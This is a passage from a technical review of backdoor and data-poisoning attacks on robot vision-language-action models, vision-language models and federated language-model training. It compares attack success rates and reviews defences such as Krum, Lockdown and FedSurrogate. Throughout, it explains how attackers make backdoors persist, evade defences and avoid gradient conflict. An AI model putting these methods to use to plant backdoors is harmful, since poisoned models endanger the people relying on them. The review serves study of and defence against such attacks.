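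Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, tested a similar attack called BackdoorVLA. Its trigger is an object in the scene, a phrase in the instruction or both, and its target is a full sequence of actions chosen at random from the benchmark. They trained the model on clean and poisoned demonstrations together. Their formula adds the average loss on each kind with equal weight. Taken literally, this would give the poisoned 4% of the data as much influence as the rest, but their description of the training suggests an ordinary mixture, so the formula is probably loose notation.

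Neither attack includes a perturbation to separate the gradients. The table compares them with ATAAT on OpenVLA. Each cell lists the clean success rate first and the targeted attack success rate second.

| Attack | Data poisoned | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAAT | 5% | 88.8 / 83.5 | 90.1 / 85.9 | – | 89.4 / 84.7 |
| ATAAT without the perturbation | 5% | – | – | – | 88.1 / 3.2 |
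| BackdoorVLA, object only | 4% | 84.8 / 79.3 | 98.2 / 98.9 | 94.8 / 5.3 | 89.2 / 17.9 |
| BackdoorVLA, object and phrase | 4% | 92.7 / 90.0 | 88.0 / 100 | 93.2 / 92.2 | 76.6 / 19.2 |
| GoBA | 10% | 86.0 / 57.9 | 92.9 / 63.1 | 80.5 / 53.0 | 58.9 / 59.6 |

None of these models collapsed. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA poisoned with GoBA did slightly better at clean tasks than the unpoisoned model on all four suites. Its clean success rate was low on Long, but the unpoisoned model's was only 53.7%.

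On the Spatial suite, a plain object trigger worked 79.3% of the time with 4% of the data poisoned, almost as often as ATAAT with 5%. On the Object suite, it worked more often than ATAAT. The papers used different targets and may have defined success differently, so small gaps mean little. But if the perturbation had a large benefit on these suites, it should be visible against a working baseline, and neither comparison shows one.

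The case for the perturbation is stronger on Long, where BackdoorVLA's object trigger succeeded only 17.9% of the time, with a clean success rate of 89.2%. This is similar to ATAAT's result without the perturbation, which suggests that plain visible triggers work poorly on this suite. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to the variety of tasks, which a few poisoned demonstrations can't cover. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased the success of their combined trigger on Long from 19.2% to 49.4%. ATAAT's 84.7% would be a big improvement if another group could reproduce it.

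The weak result on Goal probably has a different cause. The tasks in that suite share the same objects in the same places and differ only in what the instruction asks for, so the model has to learn to choose its actions based on it, and an extra object may have little influence. A phrase alone worked every time on this suite. GoBA's object trigger did reach 53.0%, perhaps because its target was the trigger object itself or because the attacker had poisoned more of the data.

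Li and colleagues also found two signs that the clean task and the backdoor compete. With longer training, the attack success rate rose and then fell, which they attribute to the model relying more and more on the clean data. Widening the LoRA adapters improved both clean success and attack success, possibly because a narrow adapter has too little room for both tasks. This evidence is indirect, since the paper reports no gradient cosines.

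### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

GoBA's targeted success rate on OpenVLA was about 58%, but the model often responded to the trigger even when the attack failed. Zhou and colleagues sorted the trials by whether the robot touched nothing, tried the attacker's task but failed, or finished it. On Spatial, the robot touched nothing in only 1.1% of trials. In 39.7%, it went for the box but couldn't grasp it or didn't put it in the right place.

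The same attack completed its task 97.0% of the time on π0, another robot model that is also better at the normal tasks, so OpenVLA's limited skill seems to account for much of the shortfall. Zhou and colleagues also found that hard-to-grasp objects led to more failed attempts. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, shows a GoBA attack in which the robot picks up and carries the box in a coherent movement instead of putting two groceries in a basket.

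Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* when they retrained GoBA and BackdoorVLA with only 1% of the data poisoned. The robot nearly always approached the trigger object but often failed later. With GoBA on an improved version of OpenVLA, the share of trials still on course fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it.

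The same attack can therefore look excellent or barely effective, depending on how it is scored. Averaged over the four suites, Huang and colleagues' GoBA model, built on the original OpenVLA, failed its instructed task in 94.2% of trials with the trigger present (the untargeted measure), but finished the attacker's task in only 7.7% (the targeted measure).

Huang and colleagues also ran a control that many papers leave out. They put the trigger object in front of an unpoisoned OpenVLA, which failed 32.3% of its tasks. This is far below the poisoned model's 94.2%, so the poisoned model was clearly reacting to the trigger. The object itself may have caused some of the unpoisoned model's failures, since its published failure rate without the object is 23.5%, though that figure comes from a different evaluation.

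*State Backdoor* uses the robot arm's starting pose as the trigger and counts any task failure as a success for the attack. Guo and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and tested five models on a real arm. With OpenVLA, the attack succeeded in 92% to 95% of trials, and clean success stayed within about two percentage points of the unpoisoned model's. But robot models can fail from an unfamiliar starting pose even without a backdoor, as in the tests that Kadam and Parsa describe. Testing an unpoisoned model from the trigger pose is therefore more important here than for most attacks. The main results don't include that test, so some of the failures may not be due to the poisoning.

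Like ATAAT, State Backdoor uses a substitute model to choose its trigger. Its attack success rate stayed between 89% and 91% with each of five substitutes, so the choice of substitute hardly mattered. ATAAT's reliance on the right substitute may therefore be specific to triggers that make faint changes to an image.

### When only 1% of the data is poisoned

Huang and colleagues' attack completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials with 1% of the data poisoned, averaged over four robot models and four suites. The strongest baseline, BackdoorVLA with an object and a phrase, did so in 15.5%. Huang and colleagues' attacker has full access to the model and controls its training, so this isn't a comparison between two attackers who control only data. The attacker trains one LoRA adapter on the clean examples and another on the poisoned ones, and adjusts the look, size and position of the trigger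 object by observing how the model responds to it.

Their experiments on the improved OpenVLA show how much each part contributed on Spatial.

| Trigger | Training | Clean success | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full method with separate adapters | 95.2% | 20.4% |
| Optimised | One shared adapter | 89.2% | 68.8% |
| Optimised | Full method with separate adapters | 95.2% | 86.4% |

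The better trigger raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points, while separating the two tasks in training raised it by about 18. An attacker who only supplies data could in principle benefit from a better trigger too, but they would need a model to test it on, which is easier to get when the victim starts from a public model such as OpenVLA. Huang and colleagues didn't test a data-only attack, and even their shared-adapter run may have included more than plain training on mixed data.

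They also measured the interference between backdoor and clean gradients. When both kinds of example updated one adapter, the average gradient cosine was −0.10, and the gradients conflicted in 68% of measurements. With their full method, the average rose to +0.09 and conflicts fell to 38%. Apart from ATAAT's −0.4, this is the best evidence so far that the two gradients can conflict in a robot model. The conflict is much milder than ATAAT's figure, however, and the model trained with one shared adapter and the optimised trigger completed most of its clean tasks and most of the attacker's.

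The two older attacks also preserved most of the model's clean performance at this poisoning rate. The original OpenVLA succeeded at 79.6% of the clean Spatial tasks under GoBA and 77.4% under BackdoorVLA, although the triggers worked in only 3.2% and 5.4% of trials. The worst result in the comparison was a fall in clean success from 94.5% to 58.2%, for GoBA on the improved OpenVLA's long tasks. That is a large drop, but 58.2% is still far above the 4.5% for Chen and colleagues' baseline. Huang and colleagues add that poisoning more of the data made the older attacks work better but often reduced clean success, whereas Zhou and colleagues found no such reduction at 10% poisoning.

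Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show the same pattern more clearly. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested 12 attacks on two of these models, mostly with standard fine-tuning. One backdoor was meant to make the model refuse to answer. With about 1% of the data poisoned, a text trigger caused a refusal at least 99.9% of the time. A small image patch never caused one in LLaVA-1.5 and caused one 5.2% of the time in the other model. Clean performance was the same whether or not the backdoor worked.

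With 5% of the data poisoned, the same patch caused a refusal in 99.3% of trials. It was less reliable at making the model describe a different image, but its success rate still rose from 0.6% to 59.5%. A few more poisoned examples were enough to make a plain patch work without a perturbation to separate the gradients. Even with 1% of the data poisoned, a trigger spread across the whole image caused refusals 97.3% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 and 64.3% in the other model.

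Text triggers worked much better than visual ones in both kinds of model. When *BackdoorVLM* combined a phrase with an image trigger, the phrase alone usually set off the backdoor, while the image alone almost never did. In Li and colleagues' tests on OpenVLA, a phrase worked 86% of the time on average and an object 50%. However, an attacker who uses a phrase must later get it into the robot's instructions.

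The patch experiments also bear on whether OpenVLA's frozen image encoder and small adapters make it prone to conflict. With the image encoder frozen and LoRA adapters elsewhere, the patch still caused a refusal 99.5% of the time at a 5% poisoning rate, and the model scored only about one point lower on ordinary questions than with full fine-tuning of the same parts. So freezing the encoder and using adapters do not by themselves make a plain visible trigger fail. However, refusing to answer is much simpler than moving a robot arm, and no one has run the same comparison on a robot model.

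## What changes when the attacker is one participant in shared training?

An attacker who joins a federated training run controls their own training as well as their own data, but the other participants can erase their work. In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to a group of participants. It then averages their updates, which list the change in every weight, and applies the result to the shared model:

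$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i^{t}$$

Here $K$ is the number of participants in round $t$, $\Delta_i^t$ is the update from participant $i$, and $\eta$ is the server's step size.

If the attacker is one of ten participants, averaging cuts their update to a tenth of its size. They can send a larger update to compensate, but the server can cap the size of every update (norm clipping). After the attacker leaves, each further round trains the model on clean data. If the clean and backdoor gradients conflict, each of these rounds undoes some of the backdoor.

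The attacker has one advantage over someone who only supplies data. They receive the shared model, so they can compare two successive versions to see which weights the other participants are changing most.

### Using the weights that others leave alone

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses this information to make backdoors last longer. A small share of the weights accounts for most of the length of an averaged honest update. The attacker inserts the backdoor by changing only the other weights.

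A model with four weights, all starting at 0, shows why this helps. Suppose the clean task depends heavily on the first two weights, so each later round of averaging removes half of any change the attacker made to them. The clean task hardly uses the last two, so each round removes only 2% of a change to those. The trigger works as long as the four weights add up to at least 2, and the server's cap lets the attacker move the model a total distance of 2.

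| Attack | Weights after the attack | Sum at the start | After 4 honest rounds | After 17 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4.00 | 1.97 | 1.42 |
| Quiet weights only | (0, 0, 1.41, 1.41) | 2.83 | 2.61 | 2.01 |

The ordinary backdoor starts out stronger but fails in the fourth round, while the one in the quiet weights lasts until the eighteenth.

Real models can differ from this description in two ways. First, a weight may be quiet only because it is already at its best value for the clean task, so honest training will quickly move it back if the attacker changes it. Second, the backdoor's output still depends on the busy weights, which the attacker didn't change, so honest participants' updates to those weights can weaken the backdoor. Neurotoxin restricts the attacker's update, which is not the same as making the backdoor gradient orthogonal to the clean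 one.

### How long the backdoors lasted

Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested ten tasks using three text and three image datasets. Ten devices usually took part in each round, and the attacker controlled one of them for a limited number of rounds. The server always used norm clipping. The researchers measured a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker left in which the trigger still worked more than half the time.

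| Task | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction, 10 devices per round | 17 rounds | 70 rounds |
| Next-word prediction, 100 devices per round | 56 | 154 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 116 | 279 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 943 | 1,723 |

The lifespans with 100 devices are longer partly because the attacker took part in more rounds. An appendix lists Neurotoxin's lifespan on CIFAR-10 as 405 rounds instead of 279, possibly from a run with different settings.

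The next-word results come from an LSTM, an older and smaller kind of language model. On GPT-2, which has about 120 million weights, Neurotoxin's backdoor did not clearly last longer than the ordinary attack's, which was already hard to erase.

Avoiding the weights that other participants update most also has drawbacks. When Zhang, Panda and colleagues ruled out nearly half of the LSTM's weights, the backdoor disappeared sooner than with the ordinary attack, presumably because the remaining weights could not hold it well. Neurotoxin was also more sensitive to random noise added by the server, because noise changes all weights equally, including those that other participants change little. The noise cut the backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 with Neurotoxin, and from 17 to 13 with the ordinary attack.

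The researchers also measured how sharply the backdoor loss curved around the final weights. On CIFAR-10, the steepest curvature was 899 after the ordinary attack and 210 after Neurotoxin. A flatter loss rises less when training by honest participants moves the weights, which may partly explain why Neurotoxin's backdoor lasts longer.

In *BackFed*, a benchmark of federated attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found two weaknesses in this evidence. The original Neurotoxin evaluation trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, so the backdoor lifespans it reported may partly measure how long the model retains particular examples. Neurotoxin's advantage also depended on whether the attacker's devices shared a dataset. Dao and colleagues explain that devices with different data avoid different weights, so together they change more of the weights that honest participants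 use.

### Choosing layers

Later attacks target whole layers as well as individual weights. In *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023), Zhuang, Yu and colleagues found that a few layers account for most of a backdoor's effect. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how to check this by swapping layers between a clean model and a backdoored one. Putting a clean copy of a critical layer into the backdoored model sharply reduces the attack success rate, while putting the backdoored critical layers into the clean model transfers the backdoor. Zhuang and colleagues report that attacking only these layers worked against seven defences when 10% of participants were malicious.

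*SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) combines layer selection with Neurotoxin's idea and tests the result on language models. On GPT-2, the trigger kept working more than half the time for 355 rounds with an ordinary attack, 391 with Neurotoxin and 565 with SDBA. The paper is inconsistent about whether these counts start at the beginning or end of the attack, but the attack lasted only 30 rounds, so this makes little difference.

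On GPT-2, SDBA's backdoor lasted longest when the attacker could change every weight in the chosen layers, so its gain did not come from avoiding busy weights. On the LSTM, avoiding busy weights helped in one of the two chosen layers and hurt in the other. Neurotoxin's explanation therefore seems to fit small models better than transformers such as GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suggest that honest updates don't easily overwrite a backdoor in a large model because it has so many weights.

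Measuring lifespan can also miss a weak backdoor that persists, because a backdoor usually counts as gone once attack success falls below 50%. *STAIN-FL* (2026) studied attacks on federated surveillance systems and found that attack success fell quickly to about 40%, then stayed at lower levels for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent case, it never settled below 20% in the 919 rounds after the attack stopped.

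### Getting help from honest updates

An attacker could benefit from the honest updates instead of just avoiding them. If the backdoor and clean gradients point in similar directions, as they did in the image classifiers described earlier, honest training should help maintain the backdoor. *SPA* (2025) tries to achieve this by making the model's features for triggered inputs resemble those for ordinary ones. In a test without defences, its attack success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds after the attack ended.

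Dao and colleagues also found that triggers optimised to resemble the target class lasted longest. On CIFAR-10, one such attack, IBA, worked every time and lasted for all 299 rounds they measured. A fixed patch worked about 58% of the time and lasted 263 rounds. But optimised triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any poisoned update, so much of their success may come from existing weaknesses in the model, which honest training isn't designed to remove.

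Making the backdoor task more distinct from the clean one may also make a backdoor durable. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) takes this approach and reports high durability.

### What robust averaging can stop

The simplest defences replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual updates. Trimmed mean discards the most extreme values for each weight, while Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Dao and colleagues tested both against a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, with the attacker controlling 10% of participants. Near the end of the attack, the trigger worked 58.2% of the time with plain averaging, 82.6% with trimmed mean and 5.1% with Krum.

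The results reversed when the attackers sent greatly enlarged updates in a single round. Attack success was 0.8% with trimmed mean but 75.8% with Krum, which tended to select one of the enlarged updates because they were close to one another. These tests did not include Neurotoxin.

Krum can also badly hurt performance on the clean task. When participants have different kinds of data, their honest updates differ too, and Krum keeps only one. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Lockdown* that Krum reduced clean accuracy on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data from 88.8% to 43.4%.

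### Why quiet weights can give an attacker away

Hiding a backdoor in quiet weights protects it from honest updates but can make the attacker's update easier to spot. In the four-weight model, an honest update might be (1, 0.8, 0.02, 0.03), which mostly changes the first two weights, while an update confined to the quiet weights changes only the last two. A server that compared which weights each participant changed would detect the difference.

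An attacker's influence is harder to see in a model with millions of weights, especially when honest participants also differ from one another. Lockdown makes participants easier to compare by restricting each one to about a quarter of the weights. During training, participants drop the weights with the smallest values and add others that have large gradients on their own data. At the end, the server deletes every weight that fewer than half of the participants selected. This should remove weights that matter only to the backdoor, because few participants are likely to select them.

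Huang, Hu and colleagues tested this defence with four attackers among 40 participants. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, it reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack from 86.4% to 3.4% and clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.1%. The defence worked better when the attackers poisoned more of their data, because their chosen weights then differed more from everyone else's.

Under Lockdown, Neurotoxin succeeded 1.8% of the time with unevenly distributed data and 2.6% with evenly distributed data. The paper doesn't give Neurotoxin's success rate without the defence, so the size of the reduction is unknown. Lockdown sends each participant only part of the model, which hides much of the information Neurotoxin needs, but the researchers gave the attacker that information anyway.

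Lockdown does not stop every attack. An attacker who knew which weights the majority would keep still succeeded 44.7% of the time with evenly distributed data. Attackers who refused to update their selection of weights succeeded 63.5% of the time, although making the selections change faster reduced this to 3.5%.

Backdoor weights are much harder to remove without this separation. Huang, Hu and colleagues found that backdoor weights in an ordinary federated model looked statistically similar to clean ones. Pruning lowered attack success to 30% only after clean accuracy had fallen by about 35 percentage points. *FLAIN* (2024) proposes reversing the training changes to weights connected to rarely active inputs, which is gentler than deleting neurons.

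### Comparing updates one layer at a time

In *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), the server measures how much participants' updates disagree in each layer by averaging the cosine distance between pairs of updates. It then groups participants by their updates in the five layers with the most disagreement and provisionally treats the largest group as honest. A second check looks for attackers inside that group and honest participants outside it. The server then replaces the suspicious layers in each rejected update with those from a similar trusted participant.

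They compared this with seven other defences. The table shows results for Neurotoxin on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, with four attackers among 20 participants. FoolsGold reduces the influence of participants whose updates are very similar. FLAME groups updates, caps their length and adds noise. AlignIns compares the directions and signs of updates, and FedGrad uses only the final layer.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attackers flagged | Honest participants flagged |
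|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.7% | 99.5% | – | – |
| FedSurrogate | 86.9% | 2.1% | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| FoolsGold | 86.1% | 1.5% | 99.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 83.5% | 1.3% | 100% | 31.9% |
| AlignIns | 87.2% | 93.2% | 30.5% | 41.9% |
| FedGrad | 82.3% | 99.9% | 1.0% | 98.0% |

Three defences stopped Neurotoxin, so an attack can be detected even when it is confined to weights that honest participants barely change. FedSurrogate's main advantage was wrongly flagging far fewer honest participants. FedGrad flagged nearly all the honest participants and almost none of the attackers.

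The test may have been somewhat easy for FedSurrogate. Attackers made five passes through their data in each round while honest participants made two, which could have made the two groups' updates easier to tell apart. The paper also describes its second check inconsistently. It says honest participants should have high scores, but the written procedure clears participants with low scores.

Choosing layers more carefully can help an attacker evade some defences. In Choe and colleagues' LSTM tests, norm clipping combined with Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, blocked Neurotoxin completely. SDBA evaded this combination, but its trigger worked more than half the time for only 13 rounds. The researchers did not test Multi-Krum on GPT-2 because comparing every pair of updates took too much computation.

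### When the server has no suspicious update to find

Defences that compare participants need to see each participant's update. Zhang, Panda and colleagues point out that deployed systems often use secure aggregation, which protects privacy by showing the server only the combined update. The server then can't check whether one participant has changed unusual weights.

There is still little evidence on large language models. *FedGraph* (2026) describes backdoors in the federated fine-tuning of these models as underexplored. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), participants in such training usually exchange only LoRA adapters. An attacker then has far fewer weights to choose from, so it may be harder to find ones that the other participants barely change. The GPT-2 experiments don't test this because the attack in them changed the model's own weights, not adapters.

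The attacker may not need to join the training at all. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which every participant was honest, but poisoned examples were scattered through their data. With less than 10% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. Existing federated defences, which are designed to detect malicious participants, failed to catch it.

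## What does control of the whole training process add?

An attacker who runs the training can decide what the model learns first, which weights each example can change and how much each loss counts. They can use this control to reduce gradient interference in two main ways. Staged training teaches the backdoor and the clean task at different times or in different parts of the model. Gradient combination computes the gradients for both tasks and adjusts them before each weight update.

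The main staged attack on robot models, BadVLA, made OpenVLA fail almost every task when the trigger was in view, with little loss of clean performance. However, it doesn't let the attacker choose what the robot does instead, and ordinary data poisoning has come close to the same failure rate. The evidence for gradient combination is weaker, and comes mostly from two attacks on ordinary classifiers in which the attacker doesn't fully control the victim's training.

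### Teaching the perception module first

In *BadVLA*, the victim pays another company, the attacker, to train a robot model. The attacker can change the data, the loss and the training procedure, but not the model's architecture. The attacker treats the model as two parts: a perception module that turns the robot's inputs into features, and the remaining layers, which turn those features into movements.

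In the first stage, only the perception module learns. The attacker keeps an unchanged copy of the original model as a reference and minimises this loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(x_i) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\|^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|f(x_i') - f(x_i)\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean input, $x_i'$ is the same input with the trigger, $f$ gives the features from the module being trained, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ gives the features from the reference copy. The alignment term, on the left, grows when the features of clean inputs drift from their original values. The separation term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the features of triggered inputs move away from those of clean ones. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the separation term counts.

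In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations alone. This stage has no backdoor loss, so no backdoor gradient conflicts with the clean one. Clean training also can't undo the perception module's response to the trigger, because the module's weights no longer change. The rest of the model learns to act on clean features but not on triggered ones, so its movements go wrong when the trigger appears.

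The second stage doesn't force the model to fail on triggered inputs, though. If triggered features still looked much like clean ones, training on clean examples would teach the model to handle both. The researchers found that the cosine similarity between clean and triggered features fell from 0.98 before the first stage to 0.21 after it. By the single-layer calculation used earlier for ATAAT, and assuming features of equal length, a training step on a clean example would change the triggered output 98% as much as the clean output before the first stage, but only 21% as much after it. A real model has many layers, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

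The paper describes the triggered features as lying in an orthogonal subspace, but the loss rewards only distance, and a cosine of 0.21 corresponds to an angle of about 78° rather than 90°.

### Why the first stage still has to balance two aims

Alignment and separation compete even in a very simple case. Suppose each input has a single feature. The reference value for the clean input is 0, the triggered feature is at 9, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the clean feature is $c$, the loss is

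$$c^2 - 0.1\,(9 - c)^2$$

This is smallest when the clean feature is at $c = -1$, not at its original value of $c = 0$, because moving away from the triggered feature lowers the loss more than leaving the original value raises it. A larger $\alpha$ would move the clean feature further.

The two features can move independently in this example, but in the real module the same weights produce both, so a change that moves the triggered features will usually shift the clean ones too. The alignment term doesn't prevent this at the start, because the module is still identical to its reference copy and the term's gradient is zero. It starts to counteract the shift only after the clean features have moved. The separation term also has no lower limit, so the attacker can't tell from the loss alone when the features are far enough apart.

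With staged training, the backdoor and the clean task therefore still conflict, but only in the perception module. A period of training on the clean task alone follows.

### Results on OpenVLA

The researchers tested a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick as triggers on the four LIBERO suites. The table shows how often the robot completed its instructed task, averaged over the suites.

| Trigger | Unpoisoned model, no trigger | Unpoisoned model, trigger present | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger present |
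|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel block | 97.1% | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0.0% |
| Red mug | 97.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 1.3% |
| Red stick | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 1.3% |

The unpoisoned model did almost as well with the trigger in view as without it, so the trigger object alone can't explain the failures. The individual figures differ by multiples of about 1.7 percentage points, which suggests 60 trials per suite. With so few trials, differences of a few points in clean success mean little, but a fall from about 95% to zero is far too large to be chance.

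The paper's attack success rate multiplies the share of performance the model lost when triggered by the share of clean performance it kept, so it is not simply the failure rate. The attack scored 98.3% with the pixel block, 97.8% with the mug and 96.1% with the stick. The paper also gives an average of 98.8% for the pixel block, because one of its tables uses a slightly lower clean baseline for the suite of long tasks.

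All of these figures are for untargeted attacks. In the recorded movements, the arm started normally, drifted from its path and then missed the object, as small errors built up over many steps. The second stage never pairs a triggered image with a movement, so the attacker cannot choose which movement the trigger causes. The paper leaves targeted attacks to future work, although its introduction describes the method as "precise control injection".

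Li and colleagues repeated the attack on OpenVLA and two other robot models, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. With either a pixel patch or a red mug as the trigger, each model failed 98% to 100% of its tasks on average. They report that performance without the trigger held up. These results are good evidence that the attack isn't specific to one model, though neither group tested BadVLA on a real robot.

Li and colleagues counted every failed task as a successful attack, and they warn that this measure is hard to interpret when a model often fails anyway. When they poisoned SpatialVLA with their own attack, for example, it completed only 14% to 23% of the long tasks even when no trigger was present. A model that failed every task, with or without a trigger, would score 100% by their measure and 0% by the formula in *BadVLA*.

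### What each part of the method does

The researchers also removed the parts of the method one at a time, using the pixel block as the trigger.

| Version | Clean success | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| No separation term | 92.1% | 1.2% |
| No alignment term | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| No second stage | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model trained in the same two stages but without the separation term hardly reacted to the trigger. The backdoor therefore comes from separating the features, not from the staged training itself.

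Without the alignment term, the backdoor works as well as before, but the model does worse on clean tasks. The reported attack success rate falls to 76.5%, but in every suite that rate equals the share of clean performance that the model kept. By the paper's formula, this is possible only if the model failed every task with the trigger present. Clean performance suffered most on the long tasks, where the success rate fell to 38.3%.

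After the first stage alone, the model couldn't complete a single clean task, even though the alignment term was meant to keep its clean features in place. Small shifts in the features were presumably enough to disrupt the layers that choose the movements. Training those layers on clean data in the second stage brought clean success back to 95.9%. The attack works because this second stage can repair the damage while leaving the backdoor intact. The paper also reports that the backdoor often survives further fine-tuning on other tasks.

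### Could the attacker have managed with less?

BadVLA looks far better than the baselines in its own paper, which left OpenVLA unable to do any task with or without the trigger. One baseline was the data-poisoning attack that used random movements as labels, and Guo and colleagues' results on SmolVLA suggest that such labels are unusually harmful.

In the other baseline, the attacker controlled the loss but trained the model on clean and triggered inputs together. The backdoor loss pushed the triggered movements as far as possible from the correct ones. This baseline failed, but that doesn't show that joint training can't work, because the comparison tested only one way of balancing the losses. The two losses had equal weights but may not have had equal influence, since the clean loss was a log-probability and the backdoor loss was a squared distance. An attacker who controls training could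 try other weights.

Data poisoning works much better when the poisoned examples are consistent with one another. Li and colleagues tested TabVLA, an attack that teaches the robot to open its gripper when the trigger appears. With a red dot as the trigger and 4% of the data poisoned, it succeeded 97.0% of the time on OpenVLA, and they report normal performance without the trigger. On a real arm controlled by π0-fast, it succeeded in only 20% of trials. In the tests by Huang, Chen and colleagues described earlier, a model poisoned with GoBA at a rate of only 1% failed 94.2% of its tasks when the trigger was present.

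If the attacker only wants the robot to fail, control of training seems to make the attack a few percentage points more reliable, and perhaps gives better performance when the trigger is absent. The comparisons are rough because the groups started from differently trained versions of OpenVLA. No one has tested BadVLA against well-designed data poisoning using the same starting model, trigger and measure.

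Keeping the tasks apart may help more when the attack is harder. In Huang, Chen and colleagues' targeted attack, separate adapters added about 18 percentage points. Working in stages can also help without any training. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for individual bits to change in a finished robot model. A two-stage search reached 90% untargeted attack success, while a joint search stayed below 1%.

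### Adjusting the gradients before each step

An attacker can also train on both tasks at once and change how their gradients combine. The two main rules for combining them come from ordinary multi-task learning, where developers want one model to do several tasks well.

Yu and colleagues proposed a rule called PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients). If the cosine between two gradients is negative, PCGrad removes from each one the part that points against the other. For the backdoor gradient, this means

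$$g_{\text{backdoor}}' = g_{\text{backdoor}} - \frac{g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{clean}}$$

The rule changes the clean gradient in the same way and adds the two results. If the gradients don't conflict, it leaves them unchanged, so training on one task can still improve the other.

MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm) instead takes a weighted average of the gradients and chooses the weights that make the average as short as possible:

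$$d = a\,g_{\text{clean}} + (1-a)\,g_{\text{backdoor}}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1, \quad \|d\| \text{ as small as possible}$$

The shortest average, $d$, is useful because a small enough step against it lowers every loss, as long as $d$ is not zero. This follows from the property, stated in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026), that the dot product of $d$ with each gradient is at least $\|d\|^2$. If the dot product were smaller for one gradient, shifting a little weight towards that gradient would give a shorter average, so $d$ would not be the shortest. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted the method to deep networks.

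In the worked example at the start, the clean gradient (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient (−0.4, 0.92) conflict, with a dot product of −0.4. PCGrad adds 0.4 × (1, 0) to the backdoor gradient, which becomes (0, 0.92). The same calculation changes the clean gradient to about (0.84, 0.37). MGDA gives each gradient a weight of about one half, and the weighted sum is (0.30, 0.46). The table shows the first-order change in each loss for a step size of 0.1.

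| How the gradients combine | Combined gradient | Change in clean loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% clean, 5% backdoor | (0.93, 0.046) | −0.093 | +0.033 |
| Plain sum | (0.60, 0.92) | −0.060 | −0.061 |
| Sum after changing only the backdoor gradient | (1.00, 0.92) | −0.100 | −0.045 |
| PCGrad (both gradients changed) | (0.84, 1.29) | −0.084 | −0.085 |
| MGDA | (0.30, 0.46) | −0.030 | −0.030 |

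The plain sum already lowers both losses. The backdoor loss rose in the original example because the backdoor made up only 5% of the mixture, and an attacker who controls the loss can give the backdoor more weight. MGDA's result here is half of the plain sum, because the two gradients are almost the same length.

MGDA becomes useful when the two gradients differ in length. If the backdoor gradient were ten times as long as the clean one, following the plain sum would raise the clean loss by 0.30 per step. MGDA would put about 95% of the weight on the clean gradient, and each loss would fall by about 0.077 per step. The lengths also change during training, so a fixed weight that works early may fail later. MGDA avoids this problem by recalculating its weights at every step.

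If the attacker uses PCGrad to change only the backdoor gradient, the backdoor's contribution no longer raises the clean loss, but the clean gradient can still raise the backdoor loss. If the attacker kept the 95-to-5 weighting, the backdoor loss would rise by about 0.034 per step. Changing both gradients would make it fall, but only by about 0.004.

### What the rules guarantee

Both guarantees are local and apply to plain gradient descent. Yu and colleagues note that PCGrad works with any optimiser, but optimisers such as Adam rescale the combined gradient, and directions that were orthogonal before the rescaling may not be orthogonal after it.

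The rules can also stop early. Yu and colleagues proved that, for two convex (bowl-shaped) losses and small enough steps, PCGrad reaches either the lowest total loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They argue that exact opposition is unlikely in practice because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. MGDA stops at what *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) calls a Pareto stationary point, where the shortest average of the gradients is zero. With two tasks, this means that either one gradient is zero or the two point in opposite directions.

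Gradient combination rules change the step that the training program takes, but they don't make the underlying gradients orthogonal. The finished model's clean and backdoor gradients can still have a cosine of −1, so a defender who measures them can't expect them to be orthogonal.

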